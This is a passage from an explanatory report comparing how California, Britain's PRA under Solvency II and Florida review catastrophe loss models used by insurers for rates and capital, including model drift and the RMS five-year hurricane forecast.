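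The one refusal has the same problem. The California Department of Insurance's *Declination to Specify Required Model Information* (2025) reports that the Model Advisor stopped the Cotality review partway through the hazard component. The letter notes that Cotality released the model in 2022, and it quotes the rules on best available science and on measures that reduce risk. It does not say which requirement the model failed to meet, because the decision depended on confidential information.

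Cotality petitioned again in November 2025 with version 25.1, and the review was due to begin on 5 January 2026, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Initiation of PRID Procedure* (2025). The outside participants came from an insurance services firm and a community group that works to reduce fire risk. In August 2026, Intelligent Insurer's *Third time lucky?* (2026) reported that Cotality was back with a new model for "yet another attempt", which suggests the second review also ended without a determination.

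### Whether a determination is an approval

Legally, a PRID determination specifies what an insurer must disclose but does not approve the model. The regulation defines the procedure's purpose this way, and courts can review a determination only as part of the commissioner's decision on an actual rate. *The First PRID*, fire engineer Wittasek's analysis of the Verisk review, makes the same point. The insurer still has to prove that its rate is justified.

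But the Model Advisor does more than list documents. Both letters state that the required information "establishes the model meets applicable regulatory standards". One ground for declining to issue a determination is that no information could reasonably support using the model's results, which is also a judgement about the model. Insurance Journal's *California's new take on wildfire loss models* (2025) goes further and describes PRID as a process for "approving" models.

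The letters therefore read like certification, but they have much less legal force than Florida's decisions.

| | Florida's hurricane reviews | California's PRID reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A panel, by public vote | One department official |
| If the model passes | Insurers may use it in rate filings but may not adjust it | Insurers must still justify the model and their use of it |
| If it does not pass | Insurers may not use it in rate filings | Insurers may still file with it if they publish everything the commissioner requires |
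| What the public can read | The developer's submission and an audit report | A short letter, then the required information once an insurer files |
| Outsiders who hear the secrets | None in the closed session | Participants who sign a confidentiality agreement |

This means an insurer could still file in California with a model that failed the review. It could file with Cotality's version 22.1 the day after the refusal, provided it disclosed whatever the commissioner asked for. Public disclosure may deter a developer with valuable secrets as much as a ban would.

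### The dispute over secrecy

Consumer Watchdog doesn't oppose models, but it wants the public to be able to test them. It argues that PRID evades Proposition 103 by splitting the information in two. The disclosure rule covers information provided to the commissioner, but in a PRID review the developer gives its trade secrets to the Model Advisor, who works for the commissioner's department. The Cotality letter relies on this distinction and states that "no information and data regarding this model has been provided to the Commissioner".

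The group also asked what would happen if a participant found a serious flaw during the confidential review. If the evidence was not part of the required information, the participant might not be able to use it to challenge a rate. The weights that a model gives to different risk factors are a likely source of such conflicts. A small change in the weights can greatly change the output, so consumers have good reason to want access to them, and so do competitors, who could copy them.

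Another objection is that no independent panel makes the decision. In its April 2024 comments on the draft rule, Consumer Watchdog pointed out that the department's consultants report to the department and that the draft did not bar them from having conflicts of interest. It also described a 2021 case in which the commissioner refused a hearing on a filing by the insurer Farmers, partly because outside actuaries had reviewed the wildfire scoring model Farmers used. When the group asked for the actuaries' analysis, the department withheld it to protect its internal deliberations.

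Consumer Watchdog complained in its *Catastrophe Modeling Rulemaking Comments* (September 2024) that the rule set no uniform standards and did not require developers to prove that their models were reliable and unbiased. The department's January 2025 checklist partly addresses the first complaint by providing a public list of topics, but it sets no pass marks.

Developers reply that full disclosure would destroy the value of their work. In a 2023 presentation that Consumer Watchdog quotes, Moody's listed what it would not reveal, including source code, proprietary data and sensitivity analyses that showed all possible combinations of output. With enough pairs of inputs and outputs from such analyses, a competitor could build a close imitation of the model without seeing the code. ZestyAI, which sells wildfire risk scores for individual properties, told the department in 2021 that publishing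 its data and algorithms would discourage innovation.

The California Department of Insurance argued in its *Notice of Proposed Action and Public Hearing* that the public would gain access to information about models while developers kept their trade secrets. Participants could investigate how a model works, even where the information had no bearing on rates. Under ordinary disclosure rules, a developer might have refused to let insurers use its model in California.

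That is a fair defence of the confidential stage, and in one respect California is more open than Florida, where no consumer group can question a developer about its trade secrets. But two years earlier, when the department required disclosure of models used to set individual homeowners' premiums, it argued that consumer groups could not tell whether such a model rested on credible evidence without seeing the data. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model used to set the overall level of rates.

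The arrangement also depends on outsiders being able to afford to take part. Participants can recover their fees only after the commissioner decides a rate application that relies on the determination, and the insurer that filed the application pays them. The Model Advisor reminded Consumer Watchdog of this when admitting it to the Verisk review, in the California Department of Insurance's *Consumer Watchdog's Petition to Participate and Notice of Intent to Seek Compensation* (2025). If no insurer files such an application, participants are not reimbursed. Wittasek warns that a group could spend $200,000 on lawyers and wait years for reimbursement, or never receive it.

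That figure is hypothetical but plausible. Consumer Watchdog requested $232,091 for two and a half years of work on the rulemaking itself. According to Wittasek, the other outside participants in the Verisk review were a Stanford University climate programme and an economist from the research organisation RAND. Neither depends on fees from rate cases in the way Consumer Watchdog does. In the Karen Clark & Company review, only the department remained to question the developer after both outside groups left.

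### A public model as the alternative

A model with no trade secrets would avoid most of this dispute. Florida already has one, the Florida International University model described in earlier sections. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, its origins go back to 2000, when Florida's insurance department turned to university researchers. Consumer Watchdog says it launched in 2007.

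Consumer Watchdog cites a 2022 paper in which 51% of actual hurricane losses were above the Florida model's estimates and 49% were below. The group reads this as a sign that the model is unbiased. The split is weaker evidence than it looks because it ignores the size of the errors. A model that slightly overestimated half the losses and underestimated the other half by billions would produce the same split. With public data, anyone could check how large the errors were.

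In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 429 to create a public wildfire model. The law requires public access to the model's documentation, programs, data and algorithms, according to Balber's *California to Create First Public Wildfire Catastrophe Model*. The California Department of Insurance planned to give a multi-million-dollar grant to one university on behalf of a group of institutions, according to its *Wildfire Model Fact Sheet*.

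Progress has been slow. The department invited universities to respond in March 2026, set a deadline of 22 June and expected to issue the first grant in October, according to the California Department of Insurance's *The California Public Wildfire Model*. The grant pays for development to begin. The legislative analysis describes an initial phase in which a research centre decides on the model's core elements and prepares a multi-year plan, so even on that schedule a usable model would still be years away in late 2026.

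Insurers worry that a public model could underestimate losses, and consumer advocates suspect private models of overestimating them, according to LAist's *California chases the nation's first-ever public catastrophe model for wildfires*. A public model could help resolve this disagreement if the department ran the same houses through it and a private model, then asked the private developer to explain any large difference in the loss estimates. The public model would still need good claims data, which the Florida researchers have not always had.

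### Rates since the reviews

After the department announced the first three determinations, Mercury, Allstate and CSAA were the first insurers to say they planned to file. By September 2026, ten companies had sought rate increases under the new rules. Working from their public filings, Consumer Watchdog's actuary put the increases requested or obtained at $571 million. By his count, only five of the ten companies had committed to writing new policies, for a total of 12,189. Some of the others said they already met the 85% threshold.

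Balber (2026), in *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes*, divides the total rate increases by the number of new policies to get about $47,000 per new policy. The ratio is misleading because the increases also apply to existing customers, and some were only requests. The department called the group's numbers "incomplete and premature" and promised its own.

The $571 million also does not show how much the reviewed models have added to approved rates, because it combines modelled wildfire losses with reinsurance costs, which the new rules also let insurers include. Any insurer that relied on a determination had to make the model information public when it filed. A better test of PRID would be whether outsiders can use that information to challenge a rate.

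The procedure may change before anyone can judge it on that basis. In November 2026, voters elected Jane Kim as insurance commissioner, and Kim plans to review outgoing commissioner Ricardo Lara's reforms (Jergler, 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*). Kim campaigned for a public fund of $3 billion to $6 billion that would receive the wildfire part of home insurance premiums (Ding, 2026, *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance*). Someone would still have to estimate the fund's expected losses, so the choice between public and private models would remain.

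### What other states can borrow

A regulator in another state can ask an insurer whether Florida has accepted its hurricane model or California has reviewed its wildfire model. The answer is useful but limited, because Florida's acceptance covers only the settings for Florida, and the insurer must still justify its own use of a model after a California determination.

California's disclosures may be more useful to other states than its determinations. Verisk's wildfire model covers 13 western states, according to Wittasek, so once an insurer files the required information in California, regulators in Oregon or Colorado can read it too. They can also use the public checklist to write their own questions.

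The NAIC, the state regulators' association, runs a centre that trains regulators and gives them technical help with catastrophe models. The centre does not certify models for them, so each state still has to decide whether to accept a model's results.

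## Approving an insurer's own model for solvency capital

When Florida accepts a hurricane model, every insurer in the state may use it. Under Solvency II, a supervisor decides only whether one insurer may use a particular internal model to calculate its own Solvency Capital Requirement. An internal model usually covers natural disasters along with many other risks, such as falling share prices and reinsurers that fail to pay. The catastrophe model is only one part of it, and insurers often license that part from a developer.

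Nobody certifies the licensed part for general use. If two insurers license the same hurricane model, each has to show that it suits the buildings it covers, and the supervisor can approve the model for one insurer and reject it for the other. An insurer without permission to use its own model uses the standard formula, a calculation with prescribed factors. Insurers can also apply to use a partial internal model, which might cover catastrophe risk while the formula covers the rest.

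The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises Britain's insurers. Its rules on internal models are in *Solvency Capital Requirement*. The rules came from EU law, but the PRA's rewritten version took effect on 31 December 2024, so the British and European tests now differ in places.

### The application

The insurer's board must approve the application. According to the PRA's consultation draft, *Solvency II internal models* (2023), the insurer should send a technical description, a report on the latest independent validation, and an assessment of the model's weaknesses with a plan to fix them. It should also calculate its capital requirement with both the model and the standard formula. If part of the model comes from outside the company, the insurer has to explain why it preferred that part to one of its own.

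The PRA intends to decide within six months of receiving a complete application. According to its *Review of Solvency II* (2024), the PRA promised in its final policy to make reasonable efforts to meet that limit. One respondent had complained that the process was still onerous and resource-intensive.

An insurer with permission to use its own model must use it and may not go back to the standard formula of its own accord. Otherwise it could calculate its capital requirement both ways every year and hold the lower amount.

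### Use in real decisions

The "use test" requires an insurer to show that the model plays an important role in how it runs the business. A model fails the test if its risk figures do not lead to timely action when it is needed. For a catastrophe model, the evidence might be board minutes that record a decision to stop selling policies on one stretch of coast, or a reinsurance contract whose limits came from the model. Insurance Europe lists other uses, including pricing, investment decisions and managers' pay.

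The reasoning behind the test is that an insurer has less motive to understate risk in a model it also relies on to protect its own money. Insurance Europe says that banks before the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, treated their models as tools for calculating regulatory capital and did not use the results properly in decisions.

Directors must understand the model's structure, limits and main expert judgements. The PRA may interview non-executive directors to check whether they do, according to its *Solvency II* (2024). They do not need to be technical experts, but they should be able to explain which assumptions matter most and whose advice they relied on.

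The use test is better at showing whether an insurer relies on its model than whether the model is right. Before Hurricane Andrew, the insurers who expected a maximum hurricane loss of about $7 billion did run their businesses on that mistaken belief.

### Statistical quality

The insurer must base its methods on sound statistics, current and credible information, and realistic assumptions that allow for uncertainty. Its data must be accurate, complete and appropriate, and updated at least once a year. Every quarter, the insurer checks whether the model covers all the material risks within its scope. For a hurricane model, that could mean checking whether it leaves out flooding from the storm.

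The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) sets out in more detail what makes an assumption realistic. The insurer must explain why it did not choose the relevant alternatives and be able to identify the circumstances in which it would consider the assumption false. For example, it might state that it would abandon its assumed rate of very large hurricanes after a certain number of landfalls within 20 years, or if new geological evidence of ancient storms emerged.

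The regulation also requires that the model's outputs contain no material error, meaning one that could influence the decisions of people who use the results, including supervisors. Taken literally, hardly any insurer could prove that its estimate of a 1-in-200 hurricane loss meets this condition, because the hurricane record is too short. The regulation softens the condition by requiring insurers to adjust the forecast for such errors "wherever possible".

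### Calibration to a 1-in-200 year

The 99.5% standard applies to the fall in the insurer's own funds (roughly, its assets minus its liabilities) over one year. An insurer may use a different time period or measure of risk in its model, but only if the result protects policyholders equally well.

The three-event catalogue from the first section shows why supervisors question the assumptions behind the largest losses so closely. Event C, the largest, costs $900 million and has a yearly rate of 0.003. Only that rate changes in the table below. The last column is for an insurer with reinsurance that pays the part of each event's loss between $100 million and $400 million.

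| Yearly rate of event C | Average yearly loss | 1-in-200 loss | 1-in-200 loss after reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | $7.9m | $400m | $100m |
| 0.0045 | $9.25m | $400m | $100m |
| 0.006 | $10.6m | $900m | $600m |

Doubling the rate raises the average yearly loss by 34% and the 1-in-200 loss by 125%. A real loss curve has no such sudden step, but the 1-in-200 loss still depends heavily on the rates of rare events. If all losses above a certain size become twice as frequent, the old 1-in-400 loss becomes the new 1-in-200 loss.

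The insurer has to choose a rate because the historical data cannot establish which one is right. Choosing the lower rate reduces the capital it must hold by $500 million before reinsurance. A regulator who checked only the average loss, as one might for premiums, would see a much smaller difference.

Reinsurance can make the problem worse. The insurer in the table bought cover up to its modelled 1-in-200 loss of $400 million, as the use test encourages. If the true rate of event C is 0.006, its 1-in-200 loss after reinsurance is six times the figure it planned for. The same error would have led it to hold too little capital and buy too little reinsurance.

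A supervisor might therefore ask which events produce the losses near the 1-in-200 level, where their rates came from and what happens if those rates double. Under the British rules, an insurer that finds a key assumption significantly affects its capital must explain why, and explain how it accounts for that sensitivity in its decisions. The PRA can also require an insurer to run its model on a benchmark portfolio with assumptions from external data, which resembles Florida's use of identical houses and storms.

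Catastrophe losses are only part of the total. When an insurer has a partial internal model, the default is to combine its result with the other risks by means of the standard formula's correlations. With two risks, the calculation is:

total = √(C² + O² + 2 × ρ × C × O)

Here C is the capital for catastrophes, O is the capital for other risks and ρ is the correlation between them. If C is $400 million, O is $300 million and ρ is 0.25, the total is $557 million. This is less than the $700 million from simple addition because the worst outcomes seldom coincide. If C is $900 million instead, the total is $1,017 million. Diversification reduces the effect of doubling the rate, but the total still rises by 83%.

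An insurer that models these connections itself must account for the possibility that diversification fails in extreme conditions. A very large hurricane, for example, could bankrupt some of the reinsurers that the insurer expects to pay its claims.

### Explaining profits and losses

The Commission's regulation requires insurers to carry out profit and loss attribution, which means dividing each year's profit or loss among the risk categories in the model and the main parts of the business. They must separate the risks the model covers from those it does not.

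Suppose storms cost an insurer $150 million in one year, $100 million from hurricane wind and $50 million from hail. If its model covers only hurricane wind, a third of the loss came from a risk outside the model, and the insurer has good reason to consider adding hail. The test can reveal omissions like this within a few years, but it reveals little about a 1-in-200 loss because one will probably not occur during the period tested.

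Britain's current rules have no such test. The insurer must instead explain each year why its capital requirement changed. If the requirement fell from $400 million to $360 million, for example, the insurer might attribute $30 million of the fall to selling fewer coastal policies and $10 million to a new vulnerability function. Insurers have had to send this analysis to the PRA since the December 2025 financial year-end.

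Profit and loss attribution compares the model with events, while the British analysis explains changes in the model's own output. The British analysis is better at exposing a convenient change of assumptions, but it would not reveal the missing hail. In Britain, the insurer would have to find that omission through its quarterly check of coverage or through validation.

### Validation by people who did not build the model

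Validators must be free from the influence of those who develop and run the model, but they may work for the same insurer. Under the Commission's regulation, insurers must therefore consider whom internal validators report to and, for outside validators, how the insurer pays them and what other work they do for it. Florida's auditors, by contrast, work for the public body that makes the decision.

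For a catastrophe model, the validators' work could include:

- comparing modelled losses with actual claims after a storm;
- running the model twice on the same data to see whether the results are stable;
- changing key assumptions, such as the rate of event C, and measuring the effect on capital;
- a reverse stress test, which starts from the insurer's failure and looks for the most probable events that could cause it.

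The reverse stress test is especially useful for rare disasters because it does not depend on past claims.

The PRA distinguishes validation from justification, in which the insurer gives the reasons for its modelling choices. It warns that boards may find it hard to challenge a model if they receive only a detailed technical defence of it. Directors should see the main limitations, consider whether the insurer can quantify them, and follow each problem until it is resolved.

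### Documentation

The insurer must document the model's theory, assumptions and mathematical basis, and the circumstances in which the model does not work well. For a hurricane model, those circumstances might include areas with few past landfalls or building types for which the insurer has hardly any claims.

The European documentation standard is stricter than the British rule. An independent expert must be able to understand the design from the documents and judge whether the model complies, and the outputs must be reproducible from the documents and the inputs. In its 2024 reform, the PRA dropped some detailed documentation requirements and kept those it considered necessary for a robust model.

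### Bought-in catastrophe models

The Commission's regulation applies all of these tests to the parts of a model that an insurer licenses from a third party, just as it does to the insurer's own. The insurer must also show "a detailed understanding" of the licensed parts, including their limitations, and record which alternatives it considered and why it chose this model.

The British rule requires an insurer to have "a sufficient understanding" of the model, meaning that the insurer can challenge it in a meaningful way and explain how it helps to meet the capital rules. This wording is probably more realistic for a catastrophe model, because the developer may not let the insurer see the source code.

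An insurer can still learn a good deal without the code. It can compare the model's losses with its own claims, run the same buildings through a rival model, and ask the developer for the evidence for how often the model assumes the largest storms occur. It can also adjust the results if the buildings it insures are stronger or weaker than the model assumes. Insurers may not make such adjustments in Florida rate filings, but under Solvency II, failing to consider them could count against the insurer.

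The insurer must explain the model, but the developer has the information needed to do so. If the developer won't say how it chose the rate of event C, the insurer must find other support for the rate or use a different model. Large insurers can press the developer by threatening to take their business elsewhere, but small ones will find that harder.

The European approach also repeats work. If ten insurers license the same model, each must justify it and the supervisor must review all ten justifications. A central review like Florida's would take less work, but it could not establish whether the model suits each insurer's buildings and policies. It might work better to review the shared science once and each insurer's use of the model separately.

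### Nineteen approvals and a set of yardsticks

The PRA approved 19 internal models together in the second half of 2015, for use from 1 January 2016, when Solvency II took effect. Sam Woods, then its executive director for insurance, explained in *Reflections on the 2015 Solvency II model approval process* how the PRA had used a set of numerical yardsticks called the Quantitative Framework. These covered risks such as credit losses and people living longer than expected, and the connections between risks.

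Some insurers had objected to the PRA's numerical benchmarks. Under Solvency II, the PRA is meant to decide whether a model meets the tests, not to set the capital figure, but a supervisor with benchmarks could end up setting it. Woods replied that nobody could credibly judge a model without a view on whether its main inputs were strong enough. The PRA gave some of its views as ranges, compared insurers with their peers and allowed for differences between them. Woods also accepted that well-informed people could disagree about the size of a 1-in-200 shock.

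The PRA still uses the framework to find weak points, decide where reviewers should look first and inform the final decision, but no single number determines whether a model passes. The PRA applies the numerical indicators where risks are similar enough across insurers, so they suit a widely held type of bond better than a hurricane portfolio. Two property insurers of the same size can have very different 1-in-200 losses if one of them covers more houses on the coast.

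A significant number of insurers were not ready in 2015 and had decided to spend more time on their models. Woods expected them to apply in 2016 and 2017.

### Capital add-ons and the rules since December 2024

Under the original rules, the PRA could approve a model only if it met every test. The PRA's *Draft amendments to SS17/16* (2023) shows the old wording, which ruled out an "on-balance" judgement. Some insurers had proposed adding a margin to their results to make up for known weaknesses. The PRA accepted that a specific adjustment might help a model reach the 99.5% standard, but it did not accept a general margin as a substitute for meeting a test.

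Since 31 December 2024, the PRA has been able to permit a model with limited faults if it imposes a safeguard. The safeguard can be a capital add-on, which the insurer must hold on top of the modelled figure, or a restriction on how the insurer runs its business or uses the model. The faults must not amount to significant non-compliance, and the model and safeguards together must still meet the 99.5% standard.

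Suppose the PRA accepts the model in the three-event example except for its evidence on event C. It could permit the insurer to use the model with an add-on of $200 million, so the insurer would hold $600 million before reinsurance while looking for better evidence. The final policy also allows add-ons that change with the model's output, according to the consultancy Hymans Robertson. An add-on of 50% of the modelled loss would be $200 million at first, but it would grow if the insurer sold more policies in the storm's path.

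The insurer must make all reasonable efforts to correct the fault and report its progress if the PRA asks. If it is failing to meet the conditions, the PRA can ask for a plan to remove the affected risks from the model.

Without this flexibility, the PRA would have to refuse a good model because of one fault, and the insurer would use a standard formula that might fit its risks less well. But a temporary correction could become permanent, and the PRA's draft policy accepts that some limitations will last longer than others.

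Outsiders may also find it hard to tell that a model needed correcting. Hymans Robertson reports that the PRA dropped its proposal to make insurers disclose these add-ons and left them out of its own regular report on add-ons. British policyholders may therefore learn little about even a $200 million add-on, whereas Florida's audit reports describe errors as minor as a small copying mistake.

Insurers welcomed the shorter list of tests, but three respondents to the PRA's consultation thought new duties would offset at least part of the saving. Those duties include the annual analysis of changes in capital and a yearly statement that the model still complies.

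### Major and minor changes

Unlike Florida's acceptances, a permission has no fixed expiry date, so the supervisor's control of model changes is especially important. Each insurer has a model change policy, which the PRA must approve. The insurer can make minor changes without permission and report them every quarter, but it needs permission before making a major one. The PRA intends to consider no more than one application for changes per insurer per year, although an application can contain several changes. Until the PRA decides, the insurer continues to calculate its capital requirement with the old version.

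This can delay the use of new science. If a developer releases a better hurricane model and the switch counts as a major change, the insurer may know for months that its official figure is out of date. It must still hold enough capital in the meantime, and the PRA can impose a capital add-on.

Florida suspends a model if an error moves a loss cost by more than 1%, but the PRA sets no common threshold for a major change. Most insurers set their own as a percentage change in their total capital requirement, which can miss important changes. In the table above, raising the rate of event C from 0.003 to 0.0045 does not change the 1-in-200 loss, but it raises the 1-in-250 loss from $400 million to $900 million. Another increase of similar size would more than double the 1-in-200 loss too. The PRA prefers policies that also look at other points on the loss curve.

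A fundamental change of method or a revised expert judgement can also count as major, regardless of its effect on capital. This matters for catastrophe models because two large changes can cancel out. For example, an insurer might halve its storm rates, double its damage estimates and arrive at nearly the same capital figure.

Small changes can add up, so the policy must explain when a combination of them becomes a major change. The PRA suggests adding their sizes, ignoring their direction. If an insurer makes three changes of −4%, +3% and −4%, the net effect is about −5%, but the sizes add up to 11%. With a threshold of 10%, the insurer would need permission under the PRA's method, but not if it used the net figure.

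The running total usually returns to zero once a year, so an insurer that lowered its requirement by 9% every year would never reach a 10% threshold, even though its requirement would be 38% lower after five years. The PRA encourages insurers to discuss their accumulated changes before resetting the total, and it can challenge any change it thinks the insurer has misclassified.

### Model drift

The gradual loss of accuracy after approval is one form of what the PRA calls model drift. The PRA's *Solvency II* (2025) defines drift as the risk that modelled capital requirements become "less reflective of the risks" over time. Drift can happen because the insurer changes its model, or because the insurer's business or the climate changes while the model stays the same.

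The PRA's director of general insurance, Chris Moulder, described one cause in an April 2016 speech quoted by the law firm Cooley. Insurers may concentrate on refining the parts of a model that seem too cautious and pay less attention to the parts where capital may be too low. Even if every refinement were justified, total capital could still fall too far, because insurers had not looked as hard for changes that would raise it.

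The PRA's *Solvency II* (2016), published that October, was its first statement on how it would watch for drift. The PRA compares modelled capital with other measures, such as the standard formula result, premiums and expected claims. Insurers with substantial non-life business, which includes property cover, send it their standard formula figures every year. Cooley wrote that many in the market saw the original statement as "gold-plating", meaning Britain had added its own demands to EU law. That legal objection no longer applies now that Britain has left the EU, but insurers still bear the cost of a second calculation.

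Comparing the model with the standard formula works best when an assumption changes. If an insurer with an approved rate of 0.006 for event C lowered it to 0.003, its modelled 1-in-200 loss would fall from $900 million to $400 million while the standard formula figure stayed the same. But if the insurer had started with 0.003 and the true rate was 0.006, the gap between the two figures would not change, so monitoring drift would not correct the mistake the supervisor had accepted at the start.

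The Bank of England's *How does the Prudential Regulation Authority check that insurance firms are ensuring* (2020) reports that, in this monitoring from the start of 2016 to the end of 2018, modelled capital rose by much less than related measures at life insurers, with a smaller gap at general insurers. Most of the gap had ordinary explanations, such as new reinsurance or the closure of unprofitable lines. But the Bank also found possible drift at general insurers that had weakened their assumptions about insurance risk, and raised this with individual firms.

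That finding makes it harder to dismiss the worry about a "race to the bottom", as Insurance Europe did in 2018. The evidence is limited, though, because the Bank did not publish the size of the effect or separate catastrophe risk from other insurance risk. The concern has still lasted, and the PRA's business plan for 2024 again included work on model drift at individual general insurers, according to the consultancy Crowe.

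### Recent work in the EU

The standard formula, the yardstick for drift, can also go out of date. In January 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the EU's national supervisors, recommended new natural-catastrophe factors for the formula. Insurance Journal's *Europe's Insurers May Face New Capital Rules for Climate Risk* (2025) reports that this followed a two-year reassessment of floods, windstorms and other weather risks. The recommendation does not change any internal model, but if the factors rise, an insurer whose modelled catastrophe capital stays the same may have to explain why.

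The EU has also revised the Solvency II directive itself, and member states must apply the changes from 30 January 2027.

European supervisors have compared the results of approved internal models for market and credit risk. EIOPA's (2026) study of 22 participants from seven member states found moderate to significant differences in some outputs. Some of the differences came from features of the models and businesses that supervisors already knew about. The study did not cover catastrophe risk, where a comparison would be harder to arrange. Insurers can all model the same bond, but each covers different buildings, so supervisors would first have to give them an identical set of invented properties, as Florida does.

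## What certification has and has not caught

Florida has accepted hurricane models since 1996, so its record is the best evidence of what certification achieves. California made its first determinations only in 2025, and the PRA publishes little about the faults it finds in individual insurers' models.

### A hundred acceptances

The Florida Commission's list of accepted models includes models from nine organisations since 1996, six of which had models accepted under the 2023 standards. The list shows exactly 100 acceptances, counting one for each set of standards that a developer met.

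| Standards | Developers accepted under each set |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 1 |
| 1997 | 3 |
| 1998–2000 | 5 |
| 2001–2005 | 4 |
| 2006–2015 | 5 |
| 2017 | 6 |
| 2019 and 2021 | 7 |
| 2023 | 6 |

No developer has missed a set of standards and later returned to the list. Verisk, the only developer to pass in 1996, has met all 21 sets up to 2023.

The list records only acceptances, but few models seem to have failed every review. According to *Comparison of Hurricane Loss Projection Models* (2008), a presentation on the panel's work, the panel reviewed eight different models in its first 12 years. Models from seven organisations had passed by then, so at most one of the eight had failed every time.

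A pass rate this high could mean that the review is lax or that developers correct faults before the vote. Vote counts are not enough to tell which is true, because a developer that expects to fail can withdraw before the vote. Risk Management Solutions (RMS), now part of Moody's, withdrew in this way in 2007.

In June of that year, the panel also postponed its vote on Florida International University's public model. The state's insurance consumer advocate, Bob Milligan, complained that the papers had arrived too late to study. He warned that the panel might look "all form and no substance", according to *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology June 21 Meeting Recap* (2007), by the law firm Colodny Fass. The panel accepted the model on 17 August, according to the firm's *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds Meetings* (2007).

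The coding and copying errors that developers corrected around the 2025 audits support the more favorable explanation, but nobody knows how many errors remained. A better measure would be how much each developer's loss costs changed between its first and final submissions. If they rarely changed, the review would mostly be improving the paperwork.

### Accepted models in the storms of 2004 and 2005

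In May 2004, RMS announced that the panel had unanimously accepted its model for the seventh year in a row. Insurance Journal reported that the model had passed all 34 standards then in force. Within months, Hurricanes Charley, Frances, Ivan and Jeanne struck Florida and Alabama. Katrina, Rita and Wilma followed in 2005, and insured losses for the two seasons totaled $80 billion.

In *Hazardous simulations* (2021), a sociological study of the modelling business, Gray judges the models' performance to be mixed. Unlike after Andrew, insurers did not fail in large numbers. But the models underestimated demand surge, the rise in the cost of materials and repairs when several disasters strike neighbouring areas, and missed roughly 30% to 60% of the losses in some of the coastal counties where the storms hit.

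Gray attributes the missing losses in those counties to poor exposure data, meaning insurers' records of the buildings they covered. A reviewer can ask the developer how the model calculates demand surge, but faults in exposure data come from the insurer, not the model. Much of Florida's testing uses standard sets of invented buildings with complete records, so a model can pass and still produce wrong results for an insurer with bad records.

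Legal costs can confuse the comparison further. Suppose an accepted model estimates an insurer's hurricane losses at $100 million, but the insurer pays out $150 million. The insurer then finds that many roofs were older than its records stated, and with the correct ages the model estimates $120 million. Another $10 million of the payments went on lawsuits over disputed claims. Bad data and litigation explain $30 million of the $50 million gap, so only the remaining $20 million counts against the model.

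The same legal costs can also hide an error. If the model had overestimated storm damage by $10 million, those costs would have made its total look right. A developer that fits its damage curves to claims from a period with many lawsuits will build legal costs into the curves, and they will stay there even if the legislature later changes the law and the lawsuits stop.

Hurricane Wilma struck in October 2005. Late that month, private developers estimated insured losses of between $2 billion and $12 billion. In November, the university's public model estimated $7.05 billion. The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Public Hurricane Model Estimates, Losses Released* (2006) put the losses at about $6.9 billion the following April, so the public model's estimate was about 2% too high.

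The state had therefore praised the accuracy of a model that the panel had not yet accepted. One good estimate is weak evidence of accuracy, however. The university's researchers had more time than the private firms, and the state had paid for their model. The $6.9 billion was also still an estimate, and the regulator did not say whether it was limited to single-family homes, the only buildings the model then covered.

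After the storms, the panel also had a new worry about how insurers would use accepted models. Many owners had repaired and strengthened their houses since 2004. At the June 2007 meeting, members feared that insurers would overstate their losses by continuing to use a model's default damage curves instead of entering those improvements. One participant cited studies in which a fully protected home suffered 60% less damage than an unprotected one.

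Hurricane Ian, in 2022, is a more recent test, but outsiders can see only part of the evidence. Developers compare their modelled losses with claims from Citizens on a form that is a trade secret item, and Florida International University had too few Ian claims to analyse.

Guy Carpenter reported weaknesses in version 22 of RiskLink, the RMS model, which suggests that review may have missed something in these years. RMS or Moody's passed every set of Florida standards during that time, although the version accepted in Florida may have differed from version 22.

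### The five-year forecast

The largest change to the models after 2005 was in the assumed rate of hurricane strikes. Developers had used the average since about 1900. In March 2006, RMS announced that it would instead use a forecast for the next five years, which raised modelled losses by 40% in Florida and on the Gulf Coast (Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006)).

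The idea had some scientific support. As Gray recounts, government hurricane researchers found in 2001 that the Atlantic alternates between busy and quiet decades, and that the current busy period could last another 10 to 40 years. In 2005 the climate scientist Kerry Emanuel linked warmer seas to more destructive storms. If both findings were right, an average that included the quiet decades would understate the current risk. Robert Muir-Wood, RMS's chief research officer, told Institutional Investor that the historical average worked well only in a stable climate.

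However, increased storm activity in the Atlantic does not by itself show how often storms will reach land. RMS's rival AIR Worldwide, now Verisk, pointed out that other climate patterns could outweigh the long ocean cycle in any five-year period. Most research had also counted storms across the whole ocean, and estimating landfalls and then insured losses from those counts required much more work.

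RMS used expert judgement to estimate future hurricane rates. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010), a newspaper investigation, reports that in October 2005 RMS invited four scientists attending a conference in Bermuda to stay for a private discussion. It asked them how many hurricanes would form between 2006 and 2010, how many would reach land, how many would strike the Caribbean and how long the trend would last. The four gave different answers, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. RMS's estimated rate of major hurricanes striking the United States rose from 0.63 a year to 0.90, an increase of 43%.

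RMS presented the meeting as a structured debate, but one of the four, Jim Elsner of Florida State University, said, "We were just winging it". Elsner wanted to discuss where the storms would go. His research suggested that activity would shift north towards the Carolinas. He told St. John that the RMS facilitator had no time for the question. RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida.

Gray describes a more formal process, in which experts weighted 13 influences on hurricanes over several rounds until they approached agreement. This description may fit the later panels better than the first. Either way, the method was new to home insurance, where regulators had accepted the models partly because they were based impartially on the whole storm record.

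### Florida's response and its limits

RMS submitted the new version to the Florida Commission, but the Professional Team could not verify that it met several standards. According to panel member Howard Eagelfeld, the auditors were uneasy about how RMS had chosen its scientists, what it had asked them and how it had used years with warm seas (Claims Journal, 2007). According to St. John, the auditors found in a draft report that the change failed tests of credibility and bias. RMS could have asked for a second visit or argued its case before the panel, but it withdrew the model in May 2007.

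On 21 June, the panel accepted a replacement that used rates from the straight historical average. *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay* (Hays, 2007) reported that RMS still advised insurers to manage their risk with the five-year version.

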